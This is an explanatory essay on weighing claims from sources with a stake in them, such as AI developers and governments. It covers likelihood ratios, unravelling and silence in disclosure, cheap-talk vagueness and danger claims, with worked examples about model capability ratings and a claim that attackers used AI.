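| Report | Models with the ability | Models without it | Chance that a model has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tester says yes | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Seller says yes | 95 | 180 | 35% |
| Neutral tester says no | 20 | 270 | 7% |
| Seller says no | 5 | 120 | 4% |

A yes from the seller is weak evidence that a model can do the job, because the seller says yes to 95 models that can and 180 that can't. It does recognise more of the good models than the neutral tester, which says yes to only 80 of them.

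Knowing that a source has a motive is therefore only the start. The reader also has to estimate how easily the source could make the claim if it were false, and the answer changes the result a great deal:

| Chance that the seller says yes if the model lacks the ability | Belief after the seller's yes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 76% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 95% | 25% (no change) |

Whatever its motives, a company belongs near the top of this table if it charges by usage and would lose customers within a week of making a false claim. It may belong near the bottom if nobody else can try the model it describes.

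Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers. Drug research hints at how large the effect can be. Goldman cites a study of new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with company sponsors.

Past predictions are another guide, even for a reader with no expertise. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only a specialist can predict it today, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether the specialist was right. A source that keeps getting such predictions right deserves a higher ratio. AISI's forecast about its Zero Energy network could also be checked without expertise, and by November any newspaper reader could see that it had failed.

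*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that methods for judging experts from the outside won't reliably lead a novice to a better-justified judgement. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures for how much a motive should lower belief. A rough estimate is still useful, because a reader who refuses to make one will usually end up believing the seller completely or ignoring it.

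### When the seller says no

A seller that says its model lacks a desirable ability is speaking against its own interest. In the example, the seller's denial lowers the reader's belief to 4%, while a denial from the neutral tester lowers it only to 7%. The tester overlooks the ability in 20 of the 100 models that have it, perhaps for lack of time or access. The seller overlooks it in only 5, because it knows its models well and wants to say yes.

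An admission of this kind is strong evidence only if the seller's answer depends heavily on whether the model has the ability. Suppose the seller says yes for 90% of the models that lack the ability instead of 60%. It now says no for 10% of them, and still for 5% of the models that have it. A no is then half as likely when the model has the ability as when it lacks it. This lowers belief to about 14%, so the seller's no is weaker evidence than the neutral tester's.

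Sellers can also use small admissions to make larger claims more believable. If a company admits in a system card that its model is weak at poetry, readers may be more likely to trust the card's paragraph on biological weapons. The admission is good evidence about poetry, but it is evidence about weapons only if admitting a problem there would have hurt the company no more and the problem would have been no easier to hide.

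### When two sources agree

If the neutral tester and the seller both say yes, and they worked independently, the reader can multiply the two ratios to get about 12.7. This turns odds of 1 to 3 into about 4.2 to 1, or 81%. The tester's yes alone gave 73%, so the seller's yes adds 8 percentage points.

Two sources are independent here if, when the model lacks the ability, a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. Sources that share a test or data often aren't independent. Suppose the outside tester borrows the seller's questions, and the model has seen the answers in training. When the seller wrongly says yes, the tester might also say yes half the time, instead of 10% of the time. If the tester still says yes to 80% of the models that have the ability, the ratio for its agreement is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. After two yeses, the reader's belief is then about 46%, far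 below 81% and also below the 73% that one independent tester would have justified.

In Goldman's extreme case, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by counting the followers. Goldman shows that this can also be true of less slavish followers. If a second person is equally likely to agree with the first whether the first is right or wrong, the agreement adds no evidence, even if the second person agrees only 40% of the time. For the same reason, twenty news stories about one press release usually add no evidence beyond the release itself.

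In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule because he thinks its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Part of this disagreement matters little for AI, because sources seldom copy each other blindly. Goldman allows that a second expert adds weight by going through the first expert's reasons, looking for objections and finding that those objections fail. So an outsider who spends a week trying to find flaws in a developer's argument supplies new evidence, even without running a new test.

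Shared motives cause a separate problem. *A Model of Expertise* (2001) analyses a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In that case, a long enough debate with rebuttals can bring out everything they know. The result concerns what experts choose to reveal, so two developers with the same bias could still add to each other's evidence if they ran separate tests and reported them honestly. But a reader who wants to know whether AI agents can replace office staff will probably learn more from one developer and one determined critic than from two developers.

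A whole field can share a bias. Goldman warns that researchers may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, because the field's funding depends on it. A novice who asks a second member of the field may just hear the same exaggeration. AI companies have this problem, and so do people whose careers depend on AI being dangerous.

### When silence is evidence

A developer can't always be caught in a false statement, but it can also say nothing. Two papers from 1981 suggest that silence should rarely work. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller isn't allowed to lie, and buyers know that he has counted the apples. If he says that a box holds at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because with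 seven he would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. Buyers assume that whatever he hides is bad, so he hides nothing that matters. Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose four developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50 and 30, and readers know that all four ran it. If no one publishes, readers assume each developer scored the average, 60. The developers with 90 and 70 scored higher than that, so they publish. The average of the remaining two is 40, so the developer with 50 publishes too. Only the developer with 30 stays silent, and readers infer that it scored lowest.

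Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of many facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, so a sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact shown. Likewise, if a launch page shows six comparable benchmarks and the company's narrowest lead is two points, a reader should assume that its lead on the omitted tests is at most two points, and that it may well trail on some of them.

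Companies often keep quiet. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would move their share price without affecting future earnings. Building on that work, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) explain in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* how unravelling fails. If investors can't tell whether a firm has any news, a firm with bad news can stay silent and pass for one that has none.

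Suppose the example also includes four developers who never ran the test, and readers can't tell who did. Their models would also have scored 90, 70, 50 and 30. The two tested developers with 90 and 70 still publish, which leaves six silent developers whose true average is about 53. By keeping quiet, the tested developer with 50 now looks slightly better, and the one with 30 looks 23 points better. Even perfectly rational readers can't identify the dangerous model, although no developer has lied.

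Hummel and colleagues find that a manager who only wants a high share price will disclose moderately bad news and withhold the worst, while a manager whose interests are close to the investors' will do the opposite. A developer with something terrible to hide could therefore still publish a few mildly embarrassing results in its system card, so such results don't show that a developer is hiding nothing.

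In practice, readers also infer too little from what a source leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they weren't shown. Readers of safety reports get hardly any such feedback, because withheld results seldom become public.

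A missing result is most informative when the reader knows that the test exists and that the developer almost certainly ran it. If a company reported a test for its last three models and drops it for the fourth without explanation, the reader should suspect a bad result. A test's absence from one report shows very little if no developer has ever reported such a test. A public register of planned tests, like the one for medical trials, would make more missing results informative.

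### Why interested sources are vague

The apple seller couldn't lie, because a buyer could count the apples afterwards. Many statements about AI can never be checked this way. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work assumes either that people can withhold information but not misstate it, or that they can say whatever they like. Economists call the second case cheap talk.

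*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of cheap talk. It shows that a self-interested sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the report becomes more informative as the interests of sender and receiver grow closer.

Suppose a model's ability lies anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows where. The developer wants readers to believe a figure 10 points above the truth, but no higher, because disappointed customers would leave. Exact figures from the developer are useless in this case. If readers believed them, a developer whose model is at 47 would report 57. Readers would learn to subtract 10, the developer would start adding 20, and so on.

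Readers can still learn something from a developer's choice between two words. Suppose "weak" means anything below 30 and "strong" means anything from 30 to 100. Readers who hear "weak" guess 15, the middle of the range, and readers who hear "strong" guess 65. A developer at 29 wants them to believe 39, which is 24 points from 15 and 26 from 65, so it does better by honestly saying "weak". A developer at 31 wants them to believe 41, which is closer to 65, so it does better by saying "strong". Neither developer gains by using the wrong word, so readers can believe both words.

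| How far above the truth the developer wants readers' belief to be | Most ranges it can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so its words carry no information |

In the two-word case, "strong" covers 70 points and "weak" only 30, so praise from an interested source is less precise than criticism. A chemist deciding whether to buy GPT-6.2 Astra learns little from OpenAI's belief that it is the best model in the world for scientists, and readers learned less from Lutnick's statement that DeepSeek trailed "far behind" than from the scores beneath it. Either speaker could have said the same about a wide range of results.

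A vague claim becomes much more useful once the speaker ties it to something outsiders can later measure, such as a score on a named test by a certain date. If a company has strong reasons to be specific but stays vague, the reader can treat the missing figure as another case of silence.

### When danger sells

In the cases so far, the seller has wanted one particular answer. A claim that a model is dangerous is harder to judge, because developers have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down.

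Krabbe and Walton (1993) describe a similar trap in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* Wilma, who is on the board of a coal company, joins a discussion of acid rain. If she says the problem is exaggerated, her critics call her biased. If she says it is serious, they ask why she works for a company that causes it. Critics can likewise accuse an AI developer of protecting sales if it calls its model safe, and of either advertising or hypocrisy if it calls the model dangerous while building it.

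The charge of hypocrisy can be set aside, since a developer's hypocrisy doesn't make its model any less dangerous. The two charges about motive do matter, but a reader can't use both without limit. The reader can consistently give little weight to the developer's warnings and reassurances, but can't consistently become less worried after every warning and more worried after every reassurance. The reader's initial belief must equal the average of what they would believe after each possible report, weighted by how likely each report is. In the accounting example, the seller says yes to 275 of the 400 models and no to 125, and the average of 35% after a yes and 4% after a no, in those proportions, is the original 25%.

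A reader can weigh a danger claim by asking whom the developer was addressing and what it stood to lose by making the claim. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a model is dangerous. The developer's sales team tells banks that the model can break into anything, so they should buy protection. The team might say this with probability 0.9 if the model is dangerous and 0.6 if it isn't. The same company's safety board is deciding whether to give the model an alarming rating, which would delay the launch. The board might give that rating with probability 0.5 if the model is dangerous and 0.05 if it isn't.

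| Setting | Belief after "dangerous" | Belief after "not dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch to banks | 33% | 8% |
| Rating that delays the launch | 77% | 15% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show how claims from the same company can deserve different amounts of belief depending on the context. The board's alarming rating is strong evidence because the board would seldom choose it without cause. Its reassurance is weaker evidence than a sales team's admission that the model is harmless, because only the board has a reason to reassure.

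A cost makes a claim credible only if it is larger than what the developer would gain by making the claim falsely. Suppose an alarming rating brings a company $50 million worth of publicity. If the rating also causes delays that cost $80 million, no profit-seeking company would invent it. If the delays cost $20 million, the company might have invented it for the publicity. Readers rarely know either figure, but they can look for commercial losses, such as paying customers losing access, and for signs that the company really bore them. A warning about models that don't exist yet usually costs the company nothing when it is made, so its credibility depends on its arguments.

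Whether a claim could hurt the person making it also depends on the audience. An official who tells a parliament that a rival country's model is dangerous may be asking for money. The same official risks their career by telling a minister that a domestic model is dangerous just after the minister has praised its maker.

### The cost of too much doubt

An interested source's claim is almost never evidence against itself, though readers who have learned about motives may start to treat it that way. The seller in the accounting example says yes far too often, but it still says yes more often when the model has the ability, so its yes should never push the reader's belief below the initial 25%. A positive claim can rightly lower belief only when the speaker would have said something stronger if the claim were true, as with the seller who tells a buyer expecting fifty apples that there are "at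 least six".

A heavily discounted claim can still justify action. Suppose a hospital could spend £3 million on protection against a new kind of attack that would cost it £10 million. The protection is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 30%. The hospital initially puts the chance at 25%, so it should wait. With the same ratio as before, a warning from a company that sells the protection raises the chance to only 35%, but the hospital should now buy, even though the company profits from the sale.

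Walton's *Poisoning the Well* (2006) analyses the worst form of this error, in which an attacker tries to silence an opponent by describing them as so biased that nothing they say could ever count. Krabbe and Walton recommend a milder response in Wilma's case. Her job on the coal board shifts the burden of proof to her, but she must be able to meet it. She might admit that people expect her to say acid rain is exaggerated and then point to a recent investigation by an independent agency, which her listeners should consider.

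The same applies to developers. A developer's interest in the outcome is a reason to ask for outside evidence, but once it provides some, readers should examine that evidence instead of repeating that the company has a financial motive. Readers who dismiss every warning, even those that hurt the developer's business, also remove its reason for giving such warnings. If a company delays a launch over a real danger and is only accused of clever marketing, it may launch on schedule next time.

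### Five questions for a reader

Few people will calculate a likelihood ratio over breakfast, but most of the work lies in five questions:

1. What exactly does the source claim?
2. Which way does its motive point?
3. What would it have said if the claim were false?
4. Who chose the test?
5. Who could contradict it, and how soon?

The answers to the second and third questions give a rough likelihood ratio. The fourth and fifth show how far to trust that estimate.

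In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement, meaning that the model meets OpenAI's own threshold for advancing AI research. This is a weaker claim than saying the model can build its successor alone. OpenAI had motives both for and against giving the rating. Faster research pleases investors but may alarm governments, and a High rating brings extra duties before release. The rating doesn't seem to have caused a long delay, since OpenAI released the model that same month.

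The claim does well on the third question, because OpenAI had not given GPT-6 Astra the same rating two months earlier. It is weaker on the fourth, since OpenAI chose both the tests and the threshold. Customers can't easily contradict the rating. They can find out whether the model writes good code, but they can't see how much it speeds up work inside OpenAI. Employees can see that, and a few outside evaluators may see part of it, though none of OpenAI's four November agreements is about this rating.

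A reader might guess that OpenAI would give the rating with probability 0.8 if the model deserved it and 0.3 if it didn't. Starting from even odds, the rating then raises belief that the model deserves it to about 73%. Replacing the 0.3 with 0.2 gives 80%, and replacing it with 0.5 gives 62%. The rating therefore deserves moderate belief, and an outsider's measurement of research speed would change that more than better guesses about OpenAI's motives.

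One government claim is Burnham's statement that the people who attacked Britain's work and pensions ministry in November had used AI tools. The claim is narrow, because it would be true even if an attacker had only asked a chatbot to improve the wording of one email. Burnham did not say that AI found the way in, or that the attack would have failed without it.

Burnham mostly had reasons to mention AI. A government that has lost control of its own services looks less careless if the attackers had a powerful new weapon, and he was also seeking an international agreement on AI. If the attackers had used no AI, he could have blamed criminals and promised an inquiry. Inventing the detail would have been risky, because the investigators would have known. But if the evidence was thin, he still had good reason to mention AI. There was no test for anyone to choose, and the government holds most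 of the evidence. Investigators, security firms and MPs could contradict him, though perhaps not for months.

Suppose a reader thought that three in four serious attackers use AI tools, and guesses that Burnham would mention AI with probability 0.9 if these attackers had used it and 0.5 if they hadn't. Belief in the narrow claim that they used AI rises from 75% to 84%. Many people will have taken Burnham to mean something broader, that AI made the attack possible. If the reader started with a 20% belief in that claim, and Burnham would have said the same words with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false, belief rises only to 22%. To go much higher, the reader would need a technical account of how the attackers got in and what the AI did for them.
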